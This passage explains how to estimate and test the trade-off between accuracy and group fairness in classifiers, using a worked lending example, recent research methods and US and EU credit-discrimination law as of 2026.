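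The bound is reliable because it depends only on the two base rates, but it is weak. For the lender, it allows 86.5% accuracy at a gap of zero, the same as the model-agnostic frontier in FACT, because both allow for a perfect predictor. The lender's best rule has error rates of 0.32 and 0.35, which add up to 0.67. On Adult, an ordinary neural network's error rates already satisfy the bound, so the bound gives no evidence that parity would reduce accuracy there.

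Zhao and Gordon studied fair representations, which recode people's features so that the groups look alike. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) concludes from their work that no predictor built on such a representation can minimise the errors of both groups at once. The lender faces the same conflict, because it makes the fewest errors by accepting 80 people in A and 20 in B.

### Estimating the frontier without features

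*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold formulas to measure the frontier. The method takes two values for each person: a soft label c, which estimates the class probability, and the person's group. It needs neither features nor a trained fair classifier, because the optimal rule depends only on class probability and group. The table of 200 applicants already lists both values for each person.

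They split the list at random into two parts. From one they estimate the size of each group and, for equal opportunity, the share of the population who are positive members of each. These shares and a chosen λ give the thresholds. From the other part they estimate the results of applying those thresholds:

error = average soft label + average of (1 − 2c) × accepted

where "accepted" is 1 for people at or above their group's threshold and 0 for everyone else. At λ = 0 the lender's average soft label is 0.485 and the second term is −0.24, which gives the correct error of 0.245. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of each group above its threshold. A group's true positive rate is the sum of the soft labels of the people accepted, divided by the sum for the whole group, so for A it is 58/62.

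Sharma and colleagues find the λ for a desired gap by bisection, which repeatedly halves a range. They prove that for demographic parity λ never needs to exceed the share of the larger group, because beyond that point one group's threshold passes 1 and nobody in it can be accepted. Each step tries the midpoint of the range. If the gap is still too large, λ must rise, so the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If the gap has reversed, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. The published pseudocode swaps these two updates.

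The bisection search also stops as soon as the gap is within the tolerance, which can be too early. The lender's range for λ runs from 0 to 0.5, and the first midpoint, 0.25, closes the gap completely with 66.5% accuracy. A lender who had asked for a gap of at most 0.30 would miss the rule with 72.5% accuracy. Calculating the error and gap for a fixed grid of λ values avoids this. It also fits the sample-size guarantees, which hold for a λ chosen in advance, whereas bisection chooses each λ after looking at the data.

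The guarantees themselves are demanding. To estimate the error to within ε, except with probability δ, it is enough for the second part of the list to contain

n ≥ (18/ε²) ln(6/δ)

soft labels, together with a large enough first part. For one percentage point and 95% confidence, n is about 862,000. Adult has 45,222 records, and even if all of them went into this step, the formula would guarantee only 4.4 points in either direction. Such formulas cover the worst case, and confidence bands usually give a more realistic picture of sampling error.

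Small groups make the thresholds harder to estimate. Locating a demographic parity threshold that has moved by 0.2 to within 0.01, again with 95% confidence, takes about 14,000 soft labels if the group is half the population and 1.4 million if it is 5%, like the smaller age group in the Bank data. Estimation also takes more data when λ is large or when many people are close to a threshold. All these results assume that the soft labels are the true class probabilities.

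### Tests on three kinds of soft label

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three datasets whose soft labels come from very different sources. One dataset is synthetic, with 20,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. They drew its 100 features from a separate bell-shaped distribution for each combination of outcome and group, so they could calculate every class probability exactly.

CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs with 50 extra human labels for each image, and the soft label is the share of people who chose a given answer. The original labels have ten classes, so the researchers grouped them into two, such as animals and artefacts. They used a second two-way grouping as the protected attribute, because no standard fairness dataset comes with soft labels. For Adult, they trained a logistic regression on the yes-or-no outcomes and used its predicted probabilities as soft labels.

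They compared the resulting frontier with four other methods. Exp-Grad is the exponentiated gradient method by Agarwal and colleagues, OxonFair adjusts thresholds on validation data, Fairret adds a smooth unfairness penalty to training, and MIFPO also estimates a frontier from class probabilities. Over five runs on each of three datasets, the estimated frontier had a lower error than Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret at the same gap, and it varied least between runs. MIFPO had an even lower error in almost all cases, but it handles only demographic parity, not equal opportunity.

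Several methods stayed well above the lowest possible error even where fairness required no change in decisions, and Sharma and colleagues suspect overfitting. Comparing methods with the frontier in this way is fair on the synthetic data, because the soft labels are exact. On the other datasets, the estimated frontier's position below every competitor is weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a far too optimistic estimate would also lie below them.

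Noise in the soft labels causes this kind of optimism. Suppose people are evenly divided about an image, so that any classifier is wrong half the time. If 50 people label it, one answer will usually get a small majority by chance. The estimator counts the minority's share as the error, which averages about 44%. More labels per image reduce the bias, but Sharma and colleagues leave a proper treatment of noisy soft labels to future work.

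### The dispute with MIFPO

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) introduces MIFPO. The method starts from fair representations, which assign each person a code and give a classifier only that code. Unfairness is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of each code. Error is the lowest error achievable when predicting from the code.

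Two results make it manageable to search all representations. In an optimal representation, each code needs to combine at most one type of person from group A with one type from group B. And people in the same group with the same class probability can count as one type, whatever their features. The search therefore requires only a histogram of class probabilities for each group. The probabilities come from boosted trees, whose scores are then calibrated.

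At a gap of zero, every code must be equally common in both groups, so the problem becomes one of matching. For the lender, the best matching puts each person in A in a pair with one in B. The expected errors come from giving both people in a pair the same answer.

| Person from A | Person from B | Pairs | Expected errors per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | Upper tier | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |
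| Upper tier | Middle tier | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Middle tier | Lower tier | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Lower tier | Lower tier | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |

The total is 67 errors among 200 people, so accuracy is 66.5%, exactly the figure from the group thresholds.

Kozdoba and colleagues prove that MIFPO's frontier is the same as the true frontier for classification error and demographic parity. A classifier's decision is itself a code with two values, and the total variation distance between the groups' codes is then its demographic parity gap. In the other direction, the best prediction from any code has a gap no larger than the distance between the groups' codes. An exact solution of MIFPO would therefore lie on the frontier that Sharma and colleagues are trying to estimate. This contradicts Sharma and colleagues' argument that MIFPO has lower errors because it optimises a substitute objective, a lower bound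 different from the true frontier. They conclude from that argument that a method's distance from MIFPO does not show how much the method could improve.

The difference must come from the approximations. Rounding is a more plausible cause of MIFPO's low reported error than its solver, which does not always find the global minimum, because missing the minimum would make the error too high. If the histogram has bins at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a soft label of 0.04 becomes 0 and its 4% chance of error disappears. This would matter for photographs that nearly everyone labels the same way. MIFPO also finds the best solution for a sample and reports the error on that same sample, while Sharma and colleagues keep separate data for the thresholds. The synthetic data could show which estimate is off, since the true frontier there follows from the known distribution.

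### When a model supplies the probabilities

The most serious objection to Sharma and colleagues' method is that the soft labels for Adult came from a logistic regression, so any errors in that regression carry over to the frontier, even though the estimator itself is independent of any model. The two-group example shows how far such errors can move the frontier. In the middle row of this table, a coarse model gives everyone in A's upper and middle tiers the same probability, 0.725, which is correct on average. In the last row, an overconfident model moves every probability 0.1 further from 0.5.

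| Soft labels | Accuracy with no limit on the gap | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class probabilities | 75.5% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Coarse model | 75.5% | 69.5% | 62.8% |
| Overconfident model | 85.5% | 79.5% | 70.5% |

A developer using the overconfident model would keep trying to reach an accuracy that no classifier can achieve. With the coarse model, the optimal classifier would exceed the estimated maximum accuracy by three points at a gap of 0.30. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual outcomes reveals overconfidence but not coarseness, because 58 of the 80 people who score 0.725 turn out positive, as the coarse model predicts.

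A logistic regression is more likely to be coarse than boosted trees or a neural network, because it adds up the effects of features and misses most of their interactions. In earlier experiments on Adult, Zafar and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression was 84.6% accurate, and Islam and colleagues' tuned neural network was 85.4% accurate. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the data differently, but it suggests that a frontier estimated from logistic regression could be too low by about as much as good learning algorithms differ in accuracy, and a frontier with that much error cannot be used to rank them.

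Human labels can provide class probabilities without a model only for certain tasks. Fifty people can judge whether a photograph shows an animal, and their disagreement measures how ambiguous the photograph is. But each loan has only one outcome to observe. For lending, hiring and medical prognosis, class probabilities have to come from a model that compares each person with similar people.

Calibrated soft labels are still useful because the frontier they give is attainable. Applying the thresholds to a model's own scores produces a classifier with the estimated accuracy, apart from sampling error. A researcher can therefore calculate the frontier from several calibrated models and keep the highest accuracy at each gap. The result is a lower bound on the accuracy the data allow, and a better model may raise it.

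### Losses from the data and losses from the algorithm

Wang and colleagues use the frontier to divide discrimination into aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data distribution, and epistemic discrimination, which comes from choices made in developing the model. They measure the first by the frontier itself and the second by how far a classifier falls short of it. Suppose the lender uses one cut-off for everyone and must close the demographic parity gap. Accuracy falls from 75.5% to 51.5%, a loss of 24 points. The best possible rule would lose 9 points, so 9 of the 24 come from the data and the other 15 come from using a single cut-off.

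The calculation searches the possible confusion matrices, using inequalities to rule out those no classifier could produce. It starts with a few of these inequalities. Each round finds the most accurate matrices still permitted, then adds the inequality they violate most. If the probabilities are accurate, the resulting accuracy is always at or above the true frontier, while the accuracy of any actual fairness method is at or below it. The main advantage over a single estimate is that these two accuracies can be compared, and if they are close, both must be near the frontier.

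On Adult and COMPAS, Wang and colleagues tested two fairness methods using equalised odds: Agarwal and colleagues' method and a postprocessing method called FairProjection. With a strong base model, both came close to the bound at every level of unfairness, and the gap remained small with weaker base models. Wang and colleagues conclude that further methods for these standard datasets will bring diminishing returns. However, they trained and evaluated on the same records to imitate unlimited data, so the finding concerns what the methods could achieve in principle. They calculated the probabilities for the bound from frequencies in the data, and note that in practice researchers commonly train a classifier to estimate them.

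Kozdoba and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, where FairGBM and group thresholds were considerably less accurate than MIFPO's frontier for demographic parity. Group thresholds are the optimal form of rule, so the form of the rule cannot explain a large shortfall. Either the scores were worse than the probabilities used to compute the frontier, or performance fell on the separate test data, or the frontier overstated the achievable accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence about probability estimates than about fairness methods.

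A loss that comes from the data can sometimes be avoided. Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the feature values for men in Adult and for white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and black defendants. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As they deleted more values for women or black defendants, both the frontier and the accuracy of Agarwal and colleagues' method fell. Collecting the missing information would have recovered that accuracy, which no algorithm could have done.

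### Whether the classifier may see the group

The frontier for a classifier that may not use the protected attribute can be very different. Menon and Williamson derived the optimal rule for this attribute-blind case as well. For two groups of equal size, a person with features x faces the threshold

0.5 + λ × (P(A | x) − P(B | x))

where P(A | x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group A. The threshold is higher for people who look like members of A. If the features reveal the group with certainty, the difference is 1 or −1 and the rule becomes the familiar 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such thresholds to several protected attributes at once.

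Suppose the lender sees only an applicant's tier. Both groups have the same three feature values, so A's middle tier (a chance of 0.6) and B's (0.3) merge into one with a chance of 0.45.

| Tier | Applicants | Class probability | Share from A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 70 | 0.80 | 71% | 0.5 + 0.43λ |
| Middle | 60 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Lower | 70 | 0.20 | 29% | 0.5 − 0.43λ |

With no fairness constraint, the lender accepts the upper tier, with 72.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.30. Nothing changes until λ = 0.7, when the upper and lower tiers both reach their thresholds. To close the gap, the lender must accept the same share of each tier, which limits accuracy to the 51.5% found earlier.

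| Demographic parity gap | Attribute-aware frontier | Attribute-blind frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.30 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.15 | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| 0 | 66.5% | 51.5% |

The frontiers meet at a gap of 0.30 because the best rule there, accepting the upper tier, does not require knowing the applicant's group. Below 0.30, reducing the gap lowers accuracy by 0.7 per unit for the blind lender but only 0.2 for the aware lender. A comparison made only at 0.30 would miss this difference.

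Access to the protected attribute also changes how much of the accuracy loss is attributed to the algorithm. At a gap of zero, a single cut-off falls 15 points short of the attribute-aware frontier but matches the attribute-blind one, so by the latter standard the entire fall in accuracy from 72.5% to 51.5% comes from the data. Wang and colleagues' definition of aleatoric discrimination permits either kind of classifier, so a figure for it is ambiguous unless the researcher states which kind it describes.

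Sharma and colleagues cover only the attribute-aware case. Their list of soft labels and groups contains 30 people from A at 0.6 and 30 from B at 0.3, but it does not show whether a blind classifier would receive identical inputs for all 60. Estimating the blind frontier also requires each person's probability of group membership, which usually means fitting a second model. Menon and Williamson fitted two logistic regressions on a German credit dataset, one for the outcome and one for whether the applicant was over 25. They could then change λ without retraining either model. Their classifier was generally competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance method and made fewer errors at the fairest settings.

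The blind frontier also depends on how much the permitted features reveal about group membership. If the lender added a postcode that identified each applicant's group perfectly, the best accuracy at a gap of zero would rise from 51.5% to 66.5%, even if the postcode gave no further information about who would repay.

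## Sampling error in a measured frontier

Researchers measure accuracy and unfairness on a limited number of test cases, so chance moves every point on a measured trade-off curve. The standard error gives the typical size of that movement. For the demographic parity gap it is

SE = √( a_A(1 − a_A)/n_A + a_B(1 − a_B)/n_B )

where a_A and a_B are the groups' acceptance rates and n_A and n_B are the numbers of test cases. With 200 test cases in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.05. A method with a measured gap of 0.08 could then have a true gap anywhere from zero to about 0.18, and a difference of 0.02 between two methods means little. A standard error of 0.005 takes 20,000 test cases per group, because dividing the error by ten requires a hundred times as many people.

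Testing both methods on the same people reduces the sampling error, because only people whom the methods treat differently affect the comparison. If the methods disagree on 10% of the people in each group of 200, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.07 for separate test sets but still larger than 0.02.

The smaller group usually limits the precision of the measured gap. With 20,000 test cases, the standard error is 0.007 if the two groups are equal in size, but 0.016 if they have 19,000 and 1,000 cases. The equal opportunity gap is harder to measure because it uses only people with positive outcomes. If the lender tests its most accurate rule on 200 applicants per group, the standard error is 0.04 for demographic parity and 0.06 for equal opportunity. The second is larger because only about 70 of the 200 applicants in group B have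 positive outcomes.

Sampling error also inflates gaps near zero, because the formula takes an absolute value and counts chance differences in either direction as unfairness. With 200 people per group, a classifier with no true gap has a measured gap of 0.04 on average.

Choosing the best of many models on the same test set causes the opposite bias. Suppose 20 models all accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a true gap of 0.20. If their chance errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average 0.11. With 1,000 models, it would average 0.04. Models trained on the same data tend to err together, which reduces the bias. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the smallest of the 20 gaps would average 0.15. Building a frontier from fitted models involves choosing the best one at every level of unfairness, so this bias can affect the whole curve and any area calculated from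 it. Measuring the chosen models once on new test data removes the bias, but ordinary sampling error remains.

### A confidence band from one network

Taufiq and colleagues calculate confidence limits for the frontier of one model type, neural networks. This frontier is the smallest gap such networks can reach at each required accuracy. Tracing it normally means training a separate network for each value of the penalty weight λ. They instead adapt a technique called You Only Train Once, which trains a single network that takes λ as an extra input. Training uses randomly drawn values of λ, so the network learns to handle the whole range and the user can change λ without retraining. In their experiments, training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

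The limits come from calibration data, which the researchers keep out of training. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size. With probability 1 − α, the true accuracy is within

δ = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

of the accuracy measured on n people. For 4,500 people and 95% confidence, δ is 2.0 percentage points. The usual normal approximation would give 1.0 point at 85% accuracy, but it relies on a large sample. A similar calculation gives limits for the gap.

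Suppose that at one value of λ the network's accuracy is between 80% and 84% and its gap is between 0.07 and 0.13. This network then has at least 80% accuracy and a gap of at most 0.13, so the smallest gap available at 80% accuracy cannot exceed 0.13, which is the upper limit of the band. The limit is valid even if the network is badly trained, although it will then be higher than necessary.

The lower limit depends on an assumption about how close the network comes to the smallest attainable gap. The network's gap is at least 0.07, but a better network might have a smaller gap at the same accuracy. If the difference is Δ, the smallest attainable gap at 84% accuracy is at least 0.07 − Δ. Because Δ is unknown, Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training a few more networks, usually two, at randomly chosen values of λ. If any of these has a smaller gap than the main network at the same accuracy,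 Taufiq and colleagues lower the limit by the largest such difference.

They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow, but the proof applies to a model that minimises the actual gap on the training data at a required accuracy. Their network minimises a smooth proxy for that gap. The theorem therefore gives some reassurance about large datasets, but it does not determine how far to lower the limit for a particular network.

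An auditor can plot a model against this band, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so that lower points are fairer:

- Above the band, the model is probably worse than it needs to be, because some network is at least as accurate and has a smaller gap.
- Inside the band, sampling error could explain any apparent shortfall. A small calibration set gives a wide band, so this is weak evidence that the model is a good one.
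- Below the band, the model has done better than the calculation considered likely. The auditor should suspect a lucky test sample or an estimate of Δ that was too small.

The upper limit applies to models of any kind. If boosted trees land above it, an actual network beats them. The lower limit applies only to networks, so boosted trees below it may be better than any network of that design. The 95% confidence applies to one accuracy level at a time, so a curve that leaves the band at a single point is weaker evidence of a difference than one that stays outside it.

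On COMPAS, Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same network on two test samples. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve looked clearly less fair than the other. Both curves were inside the band, while the curve of a network deliberately trained poorly was above it.

They then tested several fairness methods with three unfairness gaps on COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and the text dataset Jigsaw, using 10% of each dataset for calibration. The table gives the share of each method's results in each region.

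| Method | Below the band | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3% | 51% | 45% |
| Postprocessing (RTO) | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| Penalty on average scores | 1% | 85% | 14% |
| Penalty using smoothed score distributions | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Separately trained networks | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Almost nothing fell below the band, which supports the estimates of Δ. The extra networks lowered the limit for only two of the 12 curves, both on Adult. The shape of the frontier differed between datasets. A gap near zero was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

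### A frontier of two error rates

Overall accuracy doesn't show how errors are split between groups. In *Algorithm Design* (2022), Liang, Lu and Mu therefore define a frontier using the separate error rates of two groups. One algorithm dominates another if its error is no higher in either group, the difference between the groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly lower. The frontier consists of the error-rate pairs of algorithms that no other algorithm using the same inputs dominates.

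The lender's rules show how this differs from a curve of accuracy against the demographic parity gap. The first three rules in the table are attribute-blind and use only an applicant's tier.

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: accept the upper tier | 32% | 23% | 72.5% | 0.30 |
| Blind: also accept a random half of the middle tier | 29% | 29% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
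| Blind: accept the upper and middle tiers | 26% | 35% | 69.5% | 0.30 |
| Aware: accept everyone above 0.5 | 26% | 23% | 75.5% | 0.60 |
| Aware: also accept a random quarter of B's middle tier | 26% | 26% | 74.0% | 0.525 |

All three blind rules have the same demographic parity gap, so on the usual curve the first dominates the other two. On the error-rate frontier for blind rules, none dominates another. The second has equal error rates across groups, and the third has the lowest error rate for group A.

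Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if the best algorithm for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. The lender's tiers are balanced because middle-tier borrowers are likely to repay in group A (a 0.6 chance) but not in group B (0.3). Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. This can happen when hospitals record medical data more accurately for richer patients. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that raising both groups' errors to bring them closer together is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed.

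With balanced inputs, banning the use of group membership hurts everyone who ranks algorithms by the two groups' errors and the difference between them. For each blind rule in the table, one of the aware rules is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. But the aware rules have larger demographic parity gaps, so a lender who cares about acceptance rates could still prefer a blind rule. Another difficulty is that the last aware rule closes the error gap by making three more mistakes in group B and no fewer in group A.

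### Who bears the cost of estimation

Finite data also affect the model itself, because training has to estimate the best rule. Fallah and colleagues study this for linear regression, with squared prediction error in place of wrong decisions. Each group has its own relationship between features and outcome, but a single predictor must serve both. The designer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and wants the predictor that minimises

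w × error in A + (1 − w) × error in B

Under the conditions the researchers study, varying w traces the error-rate frontier for linear predictors. A predictor fitted to a sample will have a higher weighted error than the target, and they look for the method that minimizes this increase in the worst case.

Average error can rise slightly while error shifts substantially between the groups. Suppose one feature has the same spread in both groups, its true slope is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and w is 0.5. The best shared slope is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to each group's unavoidable squared error. If the estimated slope is 0.55, the added error falls to 0.2025 in A and rises to 0.3025 in B. The average added error rises by only 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2525, but the two groups now differ by 0.10, even though the designer meant to treat them equally. Near the best slope, the average barely changes because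 one group's gain almost cancels the other's loss.

The best way to divide a sampling budget depends on what the designer already knows. A lender may know the features of all its applicants but the repayment outcomes of only some. In that case the best fitting method estimates each group's slopes separately and combines them using the known spread of the features. With one feature, the increase in weighted error is roughly proportional to

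w² s_A σ_A²/n_A + (1 − w)² s_B σ_B²/n_B

where s is the variance of the feature in a group, σ² is the variance of the noise in its outcomes and n is its sample size. The sum is smallest when n_A is proportional to w σ_A √s_A and n_B to (1 − w) σ_B √s_B. If the weights and noise are equal but the feature's variance is four times as large in A, a budget of 3,000 outcomes should provide 2,000 from A and 1,000 from B.

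If the spread of the features is also unknown, the designer can mix the groups' slopes in the wrong proportions. This hardly matters when the slopes are similar, because every mixture is then about the same. When the slopes differ greatly, mixing them wrongly becomes the main source of error, and Fallah and colleagues find that the designer should sample the groups more equally, even if w favours one group. Misjudging the spread in either group distorts the mixture, so a large sample from one cannot make up for a small sample from the other.

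They also bound the error along the entire frontier. The bound shrinks as the square roots of the two sample sizes grow, so halving it takes about four times as many observations from each group. Their exact worst-case results cover only linear predictors, but an approximation for logistic regression shows the same uneven effect on the groups. The sampling rule is at most a rough guide for trees and neural networks.

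### Testing whether an algorithm can be improved

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the error-rate frontier for all algorithms that use given inputs. Randomly mixing two algorithms can give any pair of error rates on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable pairs form a convex set. One can find its boundary by varying the weights on the two groups' errors and, for each weighting, choosing the better decision for every combination of features. For the blind lender, accepting the middle tier causes 12 errors in A and 21 in B, while rejecting it causes 18 and 9. Accepting is better only if an error in A counts for more than twice as much as one in B.

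With real data, the researchers first estimate these expected errors from the features. They prove how the estimated boundary varies from sample to sample, and use this to test whether a given algorithm is on the frontier, whether dropping an input is optimal, and how far an algorithm is from the fairest point. The theory assumes smoothly distributed features. Tiers like the lender's violate this assumption, and the 2024 draft suggests adding a little random noise to them. A later version, Molinari's *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (2025), corrects for errors in the machine-learning estimates. When applied to hospital care management, its method produced algorithms on the frontier that improved both fairness and accuracy.

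A narrower question is whether one existing algorithm can be improved. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, answer it without estimating the frontier:

1. Split the data at random and use one part to train a candidate replacement.
2. On the other part, test whether the candidate is more accurate for group A, more accurate for group B and fairer. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain the result, is the largest of the three.
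3. Repeat with new splits and take the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false finding at 5%, conclude that the algorithm can be improved only if the median is below 0.025.

A median over repeated splits is much harder to manipulate than the result of a single split. An analyst who ran five independent tests at the 5% level and reported only the best would find a false improvement 23% of the time. The risk is lower with different splits of one dataset, because they are not independent.

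Auerbach and colleagues tested a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a care programme. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients, and the algorithm enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. They measured accuracy in each group by the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had the following year, and unfairness by the difference between the two groups' averages. Their candidate was a random forest that predicted the number of illnesses without using race and also enrolled about 3%. The table shows their results averaged over seven splits.

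| Algorithm | Illnesses, Black patients enrolled | Illnesses, White patients enrolled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.54 | 5.13 | 1.41 |
| Random forest | 7.60 | 7.35 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain. The forest's difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.43 across the seven splits, even though all seven came from the same patients. On average it was 82% smaller than the hospital's, but the test supported a reduction of at most 64% with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers measured accuracy by patients' health costs instead, they could not show that the algorithm was improvable.

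If the method finds no improvement, there may be none, the sample may be too small, or the candidate may have been poor and a better training method would have succeeded. A positive finding is less ambiguous, because one better algorithm is enough to show that improvement is possible. Unlike Liu and Molinari's frontier, the method also allows practical restrictions such as the 3% enrolment limit.

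### Outcomes that nobody observed

All these calculations assume that the test data include everyone's outcome, but a lender sees repayment only for people who received a loan. In the two-group example, the most accurate rule accepts 100 of the 200 applicants, and 74 of those accepted repay. Without outcomes for the other 100, its accuracy could be from 37%, if all of them would have repaid, to 87%, if none would. Collecting more applications under the same rule does not narrow this range. The demographic parity gap is unaffected because it depends only on the decisions.

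In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the frontier to data with missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by classification error and unfairness by the demographic parity gap, and check whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be on the frontier for any possible values of the missing outcomes. If it could not, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those values are.

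More precise estimates require an assumption about who received loans. If people with the same features are equally likely to repay whether or not they were accepted, a lender can give more weight to outcomes from accepted applicants whose features usually lead to rejection. For example, if it accepted one in four people with certain features, each accepted person's outcome would count four times. But this works only if everyone has some chance of being accepted, and the lender's most accurate rule never accepts anyone from the lower tier.

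## Choosing a credit-scoring model under discrimination law

A less discriminatory alternative is a decision rule that would meet a lender's business needs about as well as its current one while harming a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, less. In the United States, a lender can be liable for discrimination if such a rule exists. A comparison of two models' accuracy and unfairness then becomes evidence in a legal dispute, and someone has to decide how much accuracy the lender can be expected to give up.

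### The three-step test

US law prohibits disparate treatment, which includes basing a credit decision on a protected attribute. In some areas it also prohibits disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at an avoidable disadvantage. A disparate-impact case has three steps, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*:

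1. The person suing shows that the rule disadvantages a protected group, for example through a lower approval rate.
2. The lender shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would serve that need with less disparity.

Lenders usually measure disparity by the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Suppose the lender in the two-group example cannot see applicants' groups and accepts only the upper tier. It accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.40. If it also accepted the middle tier, the rates would be 80% and 50%, and the ratio would be 0.63. A rejected applicant could propose this second rule, but it is less accurate than the first (69.5% compared with 72.5%). The demographic parity gap is 0.30 under both rules, so it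 would not help the applicant.

Whether a loss of three points defeats the claim depends on how a court words the third step. Some courts ask for an "equally effective" alternative. The housing department declined to adopt that phrase in its 2013 rule, under which the test is only whether another practice could serve the lender's interests. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on one online lender, finds no numerical threshold in any of these formulations.

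### The law in late 2026

The federal basis for the test narrowed in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all consumer credit, and since 1977 its implementing regulation had included an "effects test" for disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change (NCLC, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in its *Final Rule* (2026), published on April 22 with an effective date of July 21, 2026.

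The Bureau now reads ECOA as prohibiting only disparate treatment. But the Bureau acknowledges, according to KPMG (2026), that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, or state laws on disparate impact. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted lawsuits that could take years. Courts may also reject the Bureau's reading of ECOA. Mortgage lenders therefore still have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, but for car and personal loans that duty varies by state.

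The European Union's AI Act regulates how providers build credit-scoring systems. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

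The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), notes that existing financial rules often protect customers by stopping banks from lending to them, while the AI Act is more concerned with people whom lenders exclude. ACPR also warns against treating every disparity as discrimination, because identifying discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. A measured gap can therefore start an inquiry in Europe, as it does in the first step of the US test, but cannot determine the outcome by itself.

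### Limits on using the protected attribute

The most accurate way to narrow a gap between groups is often illegal for a US lender. Ho and Xiang (2020) explain in *Affirmative Algorithms* that setting a separate credit-score threshold for each group would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither good intentions nor predictive value is a defence. The Supreme Court ruled that a pension plan could not charge women more, even though women in the relevant population lived five years longer on average. Lenders also may not use a close proxy, meaning a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it reveals someone's group.

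The law is less clear on methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in decisions, such as a covariance constraint. Ho and Xiang caution that these methods, though they look more neutral, can work like disparate treatment and still give a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a model that uses the attribute in its decisions. Their essay focuses on government agencies, but they note that much of the law for private companies is similar.

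Ho and Xiang give an example from hiring in which ignoring the protected attribute reduces both accuracy and fairness. The number of optional computing courses a candidate has taken predicts performance well for majority candidates but hardly at all for minority candidates, who take fewer because they feel alienated in class. A model that ignores group membership gives each course the same weight for both groups, so it rejects capable minority candidates. Andreeva and Matuszyk found a similar effect in lending, where removing gender from a credit model increased the bias against women (cited in *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*, 2024).

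A lender that may not use the protected attribute should therefore compare its model with the attribute-blind frontier, because the attribute-aware frontier includes decision rules it cannot adopt. It still needs to know applicants' groups to measure disparities. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders often have no record of race and estimate it from surname and address, which adds error to every measured gap. One legal way to consider group membership is through a special-purpose credit programme, which extends credit to disadvantaged groups, but the 2026 rule also added restrictions to these programmes.

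### How to search for an alternative

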